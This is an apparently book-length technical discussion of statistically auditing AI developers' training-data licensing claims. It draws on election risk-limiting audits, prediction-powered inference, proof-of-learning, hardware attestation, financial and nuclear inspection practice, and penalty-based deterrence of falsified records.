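Multiplying P-values is usually a mistake, but it is valid here because of how the test works. In the row with 1% of the corpus in each stratum, the chances of a clean sample are 0.224 and 0.23. Fisher's formula combines these into 0.20, four times their product. The easiest way to see why the product is valid is to use the imaginary gambler from the election audits.

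For one split, with shares *a* in A and *b* in B, the gambler stakes everything before each draw from A on the item being licensed, at odds that would be fair if the unlicensed share were exactly *a*. If the item is licensed, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1/(1 − *a*). If it isn't, the gambler loses it all. The gambler can't expect to gain if the true share is *a* or higher. The gambler then carries the money into B and bets in the same way, at odds based on *b*. Because the auditor samples the strata independently, the results from A don't make the bets in B favorable.

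The gambler's money is then a test supermartingale, meaning that it starts at $1, never falls below zero and, if the hypothesis is true, is not expected to grow on the next draw. The chance that it ever reaches $20 is then at most one in twenty. After two clean samples the gambler has $1 divided by the product in the formula above, so that product is a valid P-value for the split. Spertus, Sridhar and Stark (2024) prove this in *Sequential Stratified Inference for the Mean* for any number of strata and for items with any values between 0 and 1. In effect there is a separate gambler for every split, and the auditor confirms the claim only when the poorest gambler has at least $20.

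The proof also holds if the auditor uses past draws to choose the next stratum, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the upcoming draw.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a simpler method that puts a separate upper bound on the unlicensed share in each stratum and averages the bounds, weighted by stratum size. If each bound gets half of the 5% risk, this corpus would need about 290 clean draws, nearly twice as many. The method requires strong evidence about each stratum separately, even though the claim concerns only their total.

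### One violation

Suppose one of the 150 reviews finds an unlicensed document. If 2% of the corpus is unlicensed, the chance of finding at most one violation can be as high as 0.196, so the auditor can't confirm the claim.

An auditor who wanted to allow for one violation should have planned 212 draws from A and 24 from B, so that one violation in either stratum gives a P-value of 0.0496. The larger sample is well worth it for an honest developer with a few unlicensed items. If 0.1% of A and 2% of B are unlicensed, the overall rate is only 0.29%, but samples of 135 and 15 have a 35% chance of including a violation and so failing to confirm the claim. The larger plan reduces the chance of failure to 15%.

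In a sequential audit, a gambler who stakes everything is ruined by the first violation, so a more cautious gambler holds some money back. Suppose the cautious gambler's bets suit a corpus in which 0.5% of tokens are unlicensed, and the hypothesis being tested is that 2% of each stratum is unlicensed. Each clean draw multiplies the money by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015, and each violation leaves a quarter of it. A clean audit takes 198 draws, compared with 149 when the gambler stakes everything. But if the auditor finds one violation in A, the audit can continue and finish after about 295 draws, including 29 from B.

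If the one violation is in B, the same bets work badly. One of the splits to rule out has 15.5% of B unlicensed. Against that split, a gambler who expects only 0.5% stakes nearly all the money on each draw from B, so one violation leaves 3% of it. After the same 295 draws the gambler has about $3, so the P-value is still above 0.3.

The remedy is to let the bets differ from split to split. Spertus, Sridhar and Stark simulated comparison audits of two strata with 200 ballots each. The audits always ran to the cap of 400 draws when every split shared one betting rule, but averaged 57 draws when the splits were sorted into 100 groups, each with its own bets. Grouping increased the computing time from a fraction of a second to 20 seconds, which hardly matters when each review takes an hour.

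### A check that misses half

Reviewing the crawl from scratch is hard, and the reviewer may miss violations. If the check in B catches only half of them, a draw from B comes out as a violation with probability *b*/2, and the formula becomes

(1 − *a*)^*n*A × (1 − *b*/2)^*n*B

With 135 and 15 clean draws, the least favorable split now puts every violation in B, and the P-value is 0.9¹⁵, or 0.21. Doubling the sample from B to 30 brings it back to 0.0484. The weaker check therefore requires 15 extra reviews because B is small, while the same weakness in A would require 135.

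Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a version of this correction. If a check catches each violation with at least a known probability, the auditor can divide the upper bound on the rate by that probability. False alarms only raise the bound, so it remains valid. The probability is hard to know, because a trial with known bad records may not include the kinds of violation that reviewers tend to miss.

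### Three designs on one corpus

So far each item has had only one check. But software can label every item in both strata, and the developer may have totals for parts of B even without item-level records. To compare ways of using this information, suppose that all of A is licensed and 5% of B is not. The overall unlicensed rate is 0.5%, so the claim is true. The table shows roughly how many item-level reviews each design needs for at least a 90% chance of confirming it.

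| Design | Costly reviews |
|---|---|
| Stratified hybrid, allowing up to four violations | 460 |
| Cheap label on every item, with 5% false alarms | 430 |
| Cheap label on every item, with 0.1% false alarms | 208 |
| Reference values, unlicensed text scattered through B | 430 |
| Reference values, unlicensed text all in one declared source | 199 |

The hybrid requires 414 reviews in A and 46 in B. Every record in A shows a license, so the records add no information beyond what a reader would learn from the documents.

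### Correcting a cheap label

Statisticians call the second design two-phase sampling. The auditor measures something cheap on a large group, here the whole corpus, and something costly on a random subsample, then uses the subsample to correct the cheap measurement. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, adapted the idea to labels from machine learning. Their estimate of an average is

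estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*i*) − (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(*i*) − *y*(*i*)]

The first sum runs over all *N* items and the second over the *n* reviewed ones. *f*(*i*) is 1 if the software labels item *i* unlicensed and 0 otherwise, and *y*(*i*) is the reviewer's finding, coded the same way. The first term is the software's estimate, and the second is the software's average error on the reviewed items. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the "difference estimator."

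The license classifier from the earlier example catches about 95% of unlicensed text and wrongly flags 5% of licensed text. It would flag 5.4% of this corpus. Suppose reviewers examine 2,000 random items and find 10 unlicensed, and the classifier flagged nine of those 10 plus 99 licensed items. Its average error is (99 − 1)/2,000, or 4.9 percentage points, and subtracting that from 5.4% gives the correct estimate of 0.5%.

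The estimate is unbiased but imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.5% plus or minus about 0.96 percentage points. If the auditor ignores the classifier and just counts the 10 unlicensed items among the 2,000, the interval is plus or minus 0.31 points. The correction widens the interval because the 99 false alarms add far more noise than the nine correct flags remove. The corrected estimate would need nearly ten times as many reviews to be as precise as the simple count.

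A tuned version of the formula avoids this by multiplying *f* by a weight λ in both sums. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the label is biased. With λ = 0, the auditor ignores the label. The best weight for this classifier is about 0.08, which narrows the interval only from 0.31 to 0.30 points, equivalent to saving about 7% of the reviews.

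Even that saving isn't guaranteed, because the auditor has to estimate the best weight from data. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the tuned method beats the simple count only if the label's correlation with the truth exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of items reviewed. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), researchers who treat predicted labels as true ones when planning a study choose samples that are too small.

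### Rare violations and the risk limit

The intervals above rely on a normal approximation, which can fail badly when violations are rare. Suppose 2% of a corpus is unlicensed and the auditor reviews 50 items without using any cheap label. There is a 36% chance that all 50 are clean. The sample then shows no variation, so the usual formula gives a zero-width interval at 0%, and the auditor confirms a false claim. The risk of this error is therefore at least 36%, not the nominal 5%. Spertus, Sridhar and Stark demonstrate the same fault in the textbook test for stratified samples.

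Angelopoulos and colleagues also offer versions that don't rely on the approximation. The method of Shekhar and colleagues is probably a better fit for an audit, because it keeps the betting approach and allows for items of different sizes. After each draw, the gambler adjusts the result by a multiple of the difference between the item's cheap score and the average score expected from a draw. The multiple starts at zero and changes with the correlation seen in earlier draws, so it settles near zero if the scores are useless. The guarantee holds however bad the scores are, as a risk limit requires.

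A very precise classifier allows an even simpler method. Suppose the false alarm rate is 0.1% instead of 5%, and the classifier flags 0.57% of the corpus. The auditor can count all the flagged text as unlicensed without reviewing it. That leaves 1.43 points of the 2% limit for the unflagged text, and 208 clean draws from the unflagged text are enough. The classifier misses so little here that all 208 will be clean about 95% of the time. The P-value doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy, because any violations a bad classifier missed would be among the unflagged items, which the auditor samples. With 5% false alarms the method is useless, since the flagged text alone exceeds the limit.

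Even a perfect label wouldn't remove the need for a sizable sample, because the auditor doesn't know the label is perfect and has to rule out the possibility that it missed many violations. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's lower bound on checks of unflagged items, described earlier, applies even if the auditor reviews every flagged item. A good label therefore saves the extra reviews that known violations would otherwise require, but the auditor still needs most of the 149 clean draws.

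### Reference values without strata

The third design borrows from ONEAudit. The auditor takes one random sample from the whole corpus and compares each sampled item with a reference value, which is the item's own record in A and an average from the developer's totals in B. If the developer reports that 5% of B is unlicensed, every token in B gets a reference value of 0.05. As with ballots, the errors in these values cancel across B if the reported total is right.

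This hardly helps when the unlicensed text is scattered through B. The reference value is close to the truth for licensed tokens but far off for every unlicensed one, so the sample shrinks by only about 5%. It helps much more if the developer can report that one source, making up 5% of B, is entirely unlicensed and that the others are clean. Each source then gets a reference value of 1 or 0, and every comparison is exact if the totals are right. The reported rate is 0.5%, which leaves 1.5 points before the limit, so 199 comparisons without an error are enough. Stark found the same pattern with precincts.

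When the cheap and costly checks cover the same items, two-phase sampling is the natural choice, preferably in Shekhar and colleagues' form. The stratified hybrid suits a corpus whose parts need different checks, or need separate samples because different companies or countries hold them. Reference values are the simplest option when one auditor can sample from a single list and the developer has reliable totals for fairly uniform sources. A large developer might face all of these situations in one corpus, and could use reference values or cheap labels within individual strata.

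### Two checks on the same items

Applying two checks to the same sample and multiplying the results saves work but can overstate the evidence. Suppose 75 randomly drawn items all pass a license review. If 2% of the corpus were unlicensed, the chance of this would be 0.98⁷⁵, or 0.22. A second reviewer examines the same 75 items by another method and also finds nothing. The auditor assigns this result the same chance and multiplies the two to get 0.048, so the audit appears to pass.

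The correct P-value is still 0.22. If the draw missed the unlicensed text, both reviewers would find nothing, however good their methods were, so the second review adds no evidence about items outside the sample. In the two-stratum audit, the auditor can multiply the P-values because each stratum has its own random draw.

The second check can still raise the catch rate, as a second reviewer does. If the auditor wants to keep two separate tests, the gambler can bet 50 cents on each and add up the winnings. The total is a valid measure of evidence even when the tests share every item, because the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on whether its parts are independent. In this example, the total is again 0.22.

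An auditor needs no formula to combine checks that test different parts of a claim. Suppose the claim is that the licenses are in order and that the model trained on the declared files. The auditor tests the first part by review and the second by replaying segments. As with the ten assertions about source shares, each test can keep the 5% risk limit if the auditor confirms the claim only when both pass. But when two kinds of error, such as unlisted tokens and bad licenses, count toward one error limit, the auditor has to divide that limit between the tests in advance or consider every possible split, as in the two-stratum audit.

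### Using unproven checks to steer the sample

Many of the cheap checks have unknown error rates, so they can't supply a P-value. They can still show the auditor where to look.

An auditor can give suspicious material its own stratum before drawing the sample. Suppose a classifier of unknown accuracy marks 1% of the corpus as possibly pirated. A proportional sample would include only one or two of these items, but the auditor takes 30. If all 30 are clean, the P-value barely improves. Even a full review of the stratum that found no violations would reduce the sample needed elsewhere only from 149 to 147. But if most of the stratum is pirated, the auditor will almost certainly find pirated items among the 30. The guaranteed limit on the chance of confirming a false claim stays at 5%, but the actual chance becomes much smaller for false claims of this kind.

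The auditor can also pick individual items by hand, outside the random sample, for example after a tip. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* notes that election auditors can include deliberately chosen batches in a rigorous way. For training data, the safest rule is to let violations among hand-picked items justify refusing confirmation or enlarging the audit, but not to count clean items as evidence for the claim. An extra reason to refuse can't increase the chance of confirming a false claim, so the auditor doesn't need to know how accurate the tip was.

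Auditors have to give clean hand-picked items no weight because those items are weak evidence about the rest. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that reviewing only flagged items can't give a useful upper limit on how many relevant items the flagging missed. In their example, software flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences as relevant. An auditor who reviews none of the other 70,000 can't rule out that all of them are relevant. If the auditor checks 300 of those 70,000 at random and finds no relevant sentences, the limit falls to 853, with a 2.5% risk of error. Finding one raises the limit to 1,287, and finding two raises it to 1,668.

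The auditor can also use the results so far to adjust the sample. Spertus and Stark simulated a rule that stops sampling a stratum once its ballots seem unlikely to provide more evidence against the split under test. When they used one family of tests and multiplied the results, proportional sampling took about twice as many ballots as this rule. But the rule sometimes stopped sampling an important stratum too early, which led to an unnecessary full count. In a training-data audit, the same error would lead to an unnecessary refusal, so the auditor should set a minimum sample for each stratum.

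Choosing items by score is riskier. Shekhar and colleagues show that the ideal method draws each transaction with a probability proportional to the misstated money in it, which nobody knows in advance. An auditor can substitute an easily computed score, but only with a guaranteed limit on how far it can be from the true value. Without that limit, an item with a score near zero could turn out to be a violation, and it would need a very large weight in the estimate because such items are rarely drawn.

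### Setting the stopping rule

Before the first review, the auditor should publish the claim, the strata, the test, the risk limit and the largest number of reviews the budget allows. The audit then ends in one of these ways:

- **Confirmed:** the largest P-value over all splits is at or below 5%.
- **Contradicted:** the sample contains so many violations that the claim is very unlikely to be true. Ten violations in samples of 135 and 15 would be an example, since the chance of that many is only about one in a thousand if under 2% of the corpus is unlicensed.
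- **Unconfirmed:** the budget runs out before either of these happens.

At the third ending, election officials would count every ballot. Reviewing a billion training items at an hour each would take about 500,000 working years, so the auditor instead refuses to confirm the claim. This keeps the risk limit intact, since refusing can't confirm a false claim.

With one violation in 150 proportional draws, the sample doesn't support the 2% claim, but the auditor can still report at the 5% level that under 3.2% of tokens are unlicensed. This is a proper use of the same sample because the auditor fixed the procedure for calculating the upper bound in advance, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that anyone can compare such a bound with any target afterward.

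If an auditor extends a failed audit and applies the same formula to the larger sample, the risk exceeds the limit, as it would have with the 59 records in the first example. Suppose the auditor plans 150 draws, finds one violation, and continues to 236, the total that would have allowed for one violation from the start. If 2% of the corpus is unlicensed, the chance of confirming the claim at one stage or the other is 7.4%, above the 5% limit. An auditor who expects to extend the sample should use the betting method from the beginning or divide the 5% between the stages.

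If several violations come from one supplier, auditors will learn more from reading that supplier's contract than from another hundred random draws. Spertus and colleagues similarly suggest in their study of ONEAudit that a forensic audit might suit elections in which auditors expect high error rates in particular batches.

The developer can also try again after a refusal, which it could not do after a full hand count. If it commissions five independent audits of the same false claim, each with a 5% risk limit, the chance that at least one confirms the claim can be as high as 23%. The auditors could set a 1% limit for each of up to five attempts, which raises the number of clean draws needed from 149 to 228. Otherwise, the developer should have to register every audit before it starts and publish the result, so that readers can see how many attempts a confirmation took.

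## What changes when the developer writes the records

The sample sizes so far assume that a reviewer can determine the truth about each sampled item. Election auditors mostly can, because they read ballots that voters marked. A training-data reviewer usually checks files and contracts that the developer supplied, and finds them through a list that the developer wrote.

### Who controls the evidence

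| Part of the audit | In an election | Who controls it | For training data | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Paper ballot | Voters mark it, officials store it | Data file, source page, contract | Developer, apart from copies that outsiders hold |
| Record under test | Cast vote record (CVR) | Voting machine | Provenance record | Developer |
| List for sampling | Ballot manifest | Officials, who count the ballots | Manifest of items | Developer |
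| Limit on the total | Pollbook signatures | Voters and poll workers | Computing and storage logs | Developer, sometimes a cloud company |
| Custody | Seals and locked storage | Officials, with observers present | File storage and access logs | Developer |
| Random draw | Dice or another public source | Auditors, in public | Random number | Auditor, if the developer has already fixed its records |

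Election auditors don't trust the voting machine either. Their guarantee depends on a physical record outside the machine, so it holds even if the software is wrong or malicious. Fuller and colleagues call this principle software independence. An audit of hand-marked ballots would keep its risk limit even if someone falsified every cast-vote record (CVR), because the machine didn't mark the ballots.

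An AI developer can change a record, the file it describes and the list that contains both, and may need only a few employees to do it. Election officials could also tamper with stored ballots, which is why a compliance audit has to come first, but they would have to alter paper that thousands of other people had marked, with observers watching.

### When agreement shows only consistency

Suppose a developer downloads 10,000 pirated books and invents a supplier called Northfield Archive. The developer writes a contract with this supplier, gives each book a provenance record that cites the contract, lists all the books in the manifest and trains on them exactly as declared. The auditor samples one of the books. Its hash matches the record, the contract permits training, the token count is right, and replaying the training segment reproduces the checkpoint. Every check passes even though the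 contract is fake.

The error in a reported rate has two parts:

reported − true = (reported − supported by the developer's evidence) + (supported by the developer's evidence − true)

If the records list 0.5% of tokens as unlicensed, the developer's contracts support that figure, and the true rate is 6%, then the first part, the difference between the records and the contracts, is zero. The second part, the difference between the contracts and the true rate, is −5.5 percentage points. A larger sample improves the auditor's estimate of the first part but gives no information about the second. In an election, the second part is the difference between what the ballots show and what the voters chose.

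Some fields are much safer than others because an auditor can check them against the file itself. The auditor can count the tokens, identify the language and recompute the hash, no matter who supplied the file. Confirming the file's origin and terms of use requires evidence from outside the file, because they depend on what other people wrote and agreed to.

Research on verified training mostly deals with cases where a client supplies the dataset. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) considers a client who pays an untrusted company to fine-tune a model on the client's own data, so the client already knows what the company should have used. Su and colleagues also have the client publish the dataset in advance. A developer that gathers its own corpus has no client who could recognize that a book had been substituted.

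Xia and colleagues also simulated a provider that followed its declared procedure using poisoned data it had committed to in advance. None of the simulated audits caught the poisoning, because nothing in the run contradicted the records.

### Commitments made before training

A developer can publish a commitment, a fingerprint of its records, before it starts training. A common method is a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many items in pairs until only one hash is left. The auditor can later confirm that a record was in the collection by checking a short chain of hashes, without seeing the other records.

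The commitment can cover more than the text. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the trainer commits to a hash of every example and links it to a manifest of the sources, the hashes of the processing code and the rules for which data is eligible. Shavit suggests having the training chips log the commitment, to prove that it was made before the weights they later record.

If zero-knowledge proofs become efficient enough for large models, the developer could keep the data secret even during the audit. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of a calculation on the committed data, such as the share of documents from one website.

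Commitments prevent a developer from backdating its records. A developer that receives a complaint in June can't add a license to the records it sealed in January without changing the hash. It has to make any false entries before it knows what anyone will ask, and auditors who develop better tests later can still apply them to the sealed records.

But a false record stays false after the developer seals it. If the invented contract with Northfield Archive was among the records sealed in January, the commitment proves only that the forgery existed by then.

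A developer could also seal several versions and show the auditor the most convenient one. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for scientific research by having scientists post each candidate training plan to a shared ledger before anyone trains under it. The ledger keeps the verdict on every attempt, including rejected ones. Scientists can still experiment privately before they post a plan, so the ledger isn't a complete history of their work.

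### Drawing the sample after the commitment

The auditor has to draw the sample after the developer has sealed its records, using a number that nobody could have predicted. A developer that knew which 57 of its 1,000 segments the auditor would replay could train those honestly and falsify the others.

If the number used to draw the sample is calculated only from the sealed records, a developer could change a meaningless field before sealing them, recalculate the draw and repeat until the sample missed every false segment. If 50 of the 1,000 segments are false, a random draw of 57 has about a 5% chance of missing them all. The developer has a 64% chance of finding at least one such draw in 20 attempts, and more than a 99% chance in 100 attempts, which a computer can make almost instantly.

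Xia and colleagues avoid this by using a public beacon, a service that publishes random numbers on a schedule. The auditor acknowledges the sealed records, then takes the next beacon number and combines it with the records' hash to choose the sample. The design works only if the developer can't pick among several seals or beacon numbers afterward. Xia and colleagues' main prototype drew its random numbers locally, so it didn't test this part of the design. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using the hash of the next block on a blockchain instead. In Colorado, election officials roll ten-sided dice at a public meeting.

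Revealing the sample gradually creates another problem. Nguyen and colleagues let scientists delete most checkpoints after each epoch, or pass through the data, to save storage. They acknowledge that if a fixed number of checks is spread over the epochs, a dishonest scientist who has seen the last one would know they could safely falsify the rest of the run.

A developer can also influence a fair draw if the auditor uses the developer's reports to decide where to look. Xia and colleagues rank training steps by how unusual their reported losses and weight changes are, then sample more heavily from the top 15%. In six test runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the top 15% contained 9 of the 15 steps with a falsified learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change, but only 1 of the 15 skipped updates.

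The comparison of audit times used sample sizes with at least a 90% chance of selecting a falsified step, and choosing those sizes required knowing where the falsified steps were. The ranking cut audit time by 49% and 67% for two patterns of learning-rate changes, but increased it by 38% for skipped updates that the ranking missed completely. A developer that reports smooth, ordinary-looking numbers might therefore make the audit slower or less likely to catch the falsification.

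Replay is much harder to fool than these rankings. In one run of 100 steps, Xia and colleagues planted two false reports and a skipped update, then drew ten steps to check. The auditor accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the provider had reported no change in the weights but replaying the step changed them. Targeted checks later exposed the other two planted faults.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same difference between checking reported statistics and replaying training. They fabricated runs by copying statistics from genuine training. None of their statistical detectors could distinguish the fabricated runs from honest ones, but replaying randomly chosen segments caught them. The experiments covered 2,700 runs, but the networks had at most about 500,000 parameters.

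### What happened to proof-of-learning

In 2021, researchers introduced proof-of-learning, which lets someone prove that they trained a model by showing its checkpoints, data and settings. A verifier replays a few segments of the training and accepts the record if the results are close enough to the saved checkpoints. The idea was that a thief who had copied the finished model couldn't easily invent a believable training history for it.

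Other researchers soon constructed false histories that passed verification. Some took less computing power to make than honest training would have. The forgers generally exploited the verifier's tolerance for small differences and the freedom to choose the starting weights, the data or its order. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, argue that designers had relied on intuition about what a forger could do. They report that replay-based methods still had this weakness, and they also broke a newer statistical method.

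Later work fixed parts of this. Choi and colleagues derive the seed from the dataset, so a forger cannot freely choose the starting weights and data order. They believe that this and their other tests stop all the practical attacks published by 2023. Xia and colleagues require replays to match exactly, which removes the tolerance but means that the hardware and software must match too.

Chang and colleagues use the recorded checkpoints to construct synthetic data that would produce a similar training history. They then train new models on that data and test them on real examples. A forged history tends to yield poor synthetic data, so models trained on it do badly. The verifier doesn't need the original training data, which helps when that data is private.

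Proof-of-learning is meant for ownership disputes, where the verifier accepts whichever claimant's training history gives the best result. A developer under audit has no rival claimant. It also did train the model, so it has a genuine history to edit, whereas a thief has to start from nothing. Shavit points out that such a developer may be willing to spend more than the original training cost on a convincing forgery. Proof-of-learning was not designed to stop this kind of opponent.

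### Hardware attestation

An auditor could use records generated by the chips to check what they ran. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated part of a computer where even the machine's operator can't read or alter the program. When the program starts, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An auditor can check this signed hash, called an attestation, remotely.

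*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that attestation could one day let a developer prove that it didn't use a prohibited dataset, without revealing its data or weights. The auditor would first approve a training program that compares each item with a list of prohibited hashes. The attestation would then show that this program, unmodified, performed the training.

*PAL\*M* (2026) extends attestation to large generative models and to the processing of their data. It uses a multiset hash, which gives the same result whatever order the items come in. The developer can therefore add training items one by one and shuffle them without breaking the link to the declared collection.

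Scale has been the main limitation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) states that protected environments couldn't yet span several GPUs, the chips used for training. That already looks out of date, since *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) describes a system that encrypts the connections between GPUs and attests the processor and GPUs together. A frontier run can use thousands of chips in many machines, so an auditor would still have to link many attestations.

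Physical access is a more serious problem. In 2025, researchers disclosed practical attacks that extract secrets from protected machines by attaching a device to the memory. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), preventing these attacks requires changes to the hardware, though machines in closely guarded data centers are harder to attack. Guards who protect a customer from intruders are much less help to an auditor if the developer employs them. The guarantees in *PAL\*M* do not cover physical attacks, and Su and colleagues regard attestation as useful but incomplete.

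Even perfect hardware would attest only that a certain program processed certain files. The invented contract with Northfield Archive would pass through it unchanged.

### Third-party records and financial audits

Financial auditors face a similar difficulty, since a company writes its own accounts and holds most of the invoices behind them. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Its standard on audit evidence, AS 1105, requires auditors who use a company's information to test either the accuracy and completeness of that information or the company's controls over both. They must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for its purpose. Under the standard, evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone.

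Which errors an auditor can find depends on where the sample comes from. To find out whether recorded sales really happened, an auditor samples from the accounts and looks for the goods or the customer. This can't reveal a debt the company left out. Under the board's sampling standard, AS 2315, auditors looking for missing items should therefore sample from a source that would include them. For example, they might look at payments the company made after the end of the year and check whether it had recorded the debts that those payments settled.

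For training data, the first kind of test traces a provenance record to the supplier. The second might start with the developer's bank statements. If 59 randomly drawn payments for data all went to sources in the manifest, the auditor can conclude at a 5% risk limit that fewer than 5% of such payments went to unlisted sources. This test can't detect text that developers scrape or pirate, because they don't pay for it.

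Auditors also write directly to banks and customers to confirm balances. They choose whom to ask, and they send the requests and receive the replies themselves so that the company can't forge or alter them. In December 2003, Bank of America said that a document confirming about €3.95 billion in an account of the Italian dairy company Parmalat was false. A data auditor who looked up Northfield Archive independently, instead of using the telephone number on the contract, would soon find that it didn't exist.

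An outside registry can protect other parts of the evidence. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory onward, which would produce an international directory of their owners. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make the required chips. The directory would give an auditor a hardware list that the developer hadn't written, though it wouldn't show which texts those chips processed.

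Third parties can be wrong or dishonest too. A real archive may sell articles it has no right to license, and a supplier that depends on one large developer may confirm whatever that developer asks. A public web archive has less reason to lie about a page's license notice, but it may not have saved the page on the right day.

### On-site access and nuclear inspections

An auditor inside the data center can collect some evidence directly. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes network taps, which copy the traffic going in and out of AI servers. The developer would keep the copied data, and the auditor would receive only hashes of it. Later, the auditor would choose random pieces of the data, and the developer would load them into a sealed-off computer. That computer would check them and report only what the two sides had agreed to disclose.

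Cankaya designed this for rival countries, so it doesn't need a digital component that both sides trust. Each side could check the other's hardware by repeating the calculations, while cameras, sensors and guards prevent tampering. Cankaya aims to add less than 10% to the hardware's cost, and ideally less than 1%. The proposal is a working draft, and Cankaya asks engineers and security experts to find mistakes in it.

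Inspectors could also examine the chips. Shavit notes that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features, but that most ways of doing so leave damage an inspector could find. Inspecting a random sample may be enough. If a company has 100,000 chips that occasionally record the weights in their memory, about 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations within a month. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, a model from 2020, with the same probability would take about 24,000 inspections a year.

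The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the longest experience of inspecting records written by the parties under inspection. Nuclear plant operators measure their own material and keep the accounts, and governments send declarations to the agency. Inspectors then group similar items into strata, draw some at random and measure them again.

Nuclear inspectors use several kinds of instrument because there are several ways to cheat. The IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes gross defects, such as an empty container, from partial defects, where some of the material has been removed, and bias defects, which are small shortfalls that may affect many items. A simple radiation detector can find an empty container. Partial defects require more accurate instruments, and finding a bias defect may take chemical analysis in a laboratory. Inspectors make many cheap measurements and few expensive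 ones.

An approximate formula gives the number of items to measure:

*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*))

Here *N* is the number of items in the stratum, β is the accepted chance of missing a diversion, and *d* is the number of items the cheater would have to tamper with to obtain the amount of concern. For plutonium that amount is 8 kilograms. Suppose a store has 1,000 containers of half a kilogram each. If a cheater emptied 16 of them, inspectors would have to measure about 134 containers for a 90% chance of finding at least one that was empty. If the cheater instead took a tenth of the material from each of 160 containers, about 15 measurements would be enough, but the instrument would have to detect a 10% shortfall reliably. A developer that hides pirated books in a training run faces the same choice between a few large additions and many small ones.

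Inspectors also analyze the differences between their measurements and the operator's figures. If containers hold an average of 5 grams less than declared, that suggests 5 kilograms are missing from a store of 1,000 containers. The inspectors then work out whether measurement error alone could explain the shortfall.

Comparing different materials can also expose a false declaration. In 1992, the agency analyzed plutonium and nuclear waste in North Korea and found that they didn't match the country's account of its past production. This suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium.

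These checks don't help if inspectors never see the site. After the 1991 Gulf War, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors discovered a secret nuclear weapons program in Iraq, where they had been inspecting declared material for years. The agency has since gained wider access and the right to take environmental samples in countries that accept its 1997 Additional Protocol. Inspectors now consider whether a country's declarations are complete as well as correct.

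The comparison with training data has an important limit, because no instrument can measure whether a text had a license, while plutonium emits radiation however its container is labeled. Replay comes closest to an independent measurement, but it measures the training run, not the origin of the text. On-site access can therefore give an auditor strong evidence of what data the chips processed, but the auditor still needs outsiders to confirm where the data came from.

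### Penalties and the chance of detection

An audit that often misses a lie can still discourage it if the penalty is large enough. Let *P* be the chance of detection, *G* the developer's gain from an undetected lie and Λ the penalty if the auditor catches it. In Xia and colleagues' model, the developer loses the gain when it is caught, so cheating has a negative expected value if

(1 − *P*)*G* − *P*Λ < 0, or Λ/*G* > (1 − *P*)/*P*

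Suppose a developer would save €100 million by using pirated books instead of buying licenses. The last column covers the case where the developer can keep that gain even after detection, for example because the model stays on the market. The condition then becomes Λ/*G* > 1/*P*.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the developer loses the gain | Penalty needed if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
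| 0% | No penalty is enough | No penalty is enough |
| 1% | €9.9 billion | €10 billion |
| 5% | €1.9 billion | €2 billion |
| 11% | €809 million | €909 million |
| 50% | €100 million | €200 million |
| 69% | €45 million | €145 million |
| 95% | €5.3 million | €105 million |

The 11% and 69% rows come from the earlier example of a pirate library hidden in 2 or 20 of 1,000 segments, with 57 random replays. They assume that replaying one of those segments would expose the library. Concentrating the books in two segments instead of 20 raises the necessary penalty from €45 million to €809 million, unless the unusual movement of the weights exposes the developer.

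Under the EU's AI Act, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined at most 3% of that, or €600 million. If it gained €100 million by lying and would lose that gain if caught, the lie would be unprofitable when the chance of detection was above about 14%. If it kept the gain, the chance would have to exceed about 17%. These figures assume that the authorities would impose the maximum fine, which a developer might reasonably doubt.

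US law also penalizes individuals for false financial reports. A chief executive who willfully certifies one can go to prison for up to 20 years. The training-data laws described earlier have no equivalent penalty for false provenance records.

Large penalties require few false alarms. In an earlier example, hardware noise gave an honest developer a 25% chance of failing at least one of 57 replays. If any failure automatically led to a €45 million fine, an honest developer would lose an average of about €11 million per audit. The deposit in Su and colleagues' method therefore works only if cheating is more likely than honest work to fail the audit. The deposit also has to cover the cost the company avoided, the auditors' pay and any private benefit from cheating.

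Cankaya adds that a mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. If the developer can always blame a malfunction, the threat of a penalty deters cheating much less. The two sides need to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch and who decides what caused it.

### Does a partial audit deter or mislead?

The case for partial audits assumes a developer with much to lose. Choi and colleagues, Shavit and Cankaya all assume what cryptographers call a covert adversary, who cheats only if they expect to get away with it. Besides paying a fine, a large AI company caught lying could lose customers, investors and licenses. It also has to avoid detection in every audit, since a single success by the auditor is enough to expose it. If each audit has an independent 5% chance of exposing a lie, ten audits have about a 40% chance of exposing it at least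 once.

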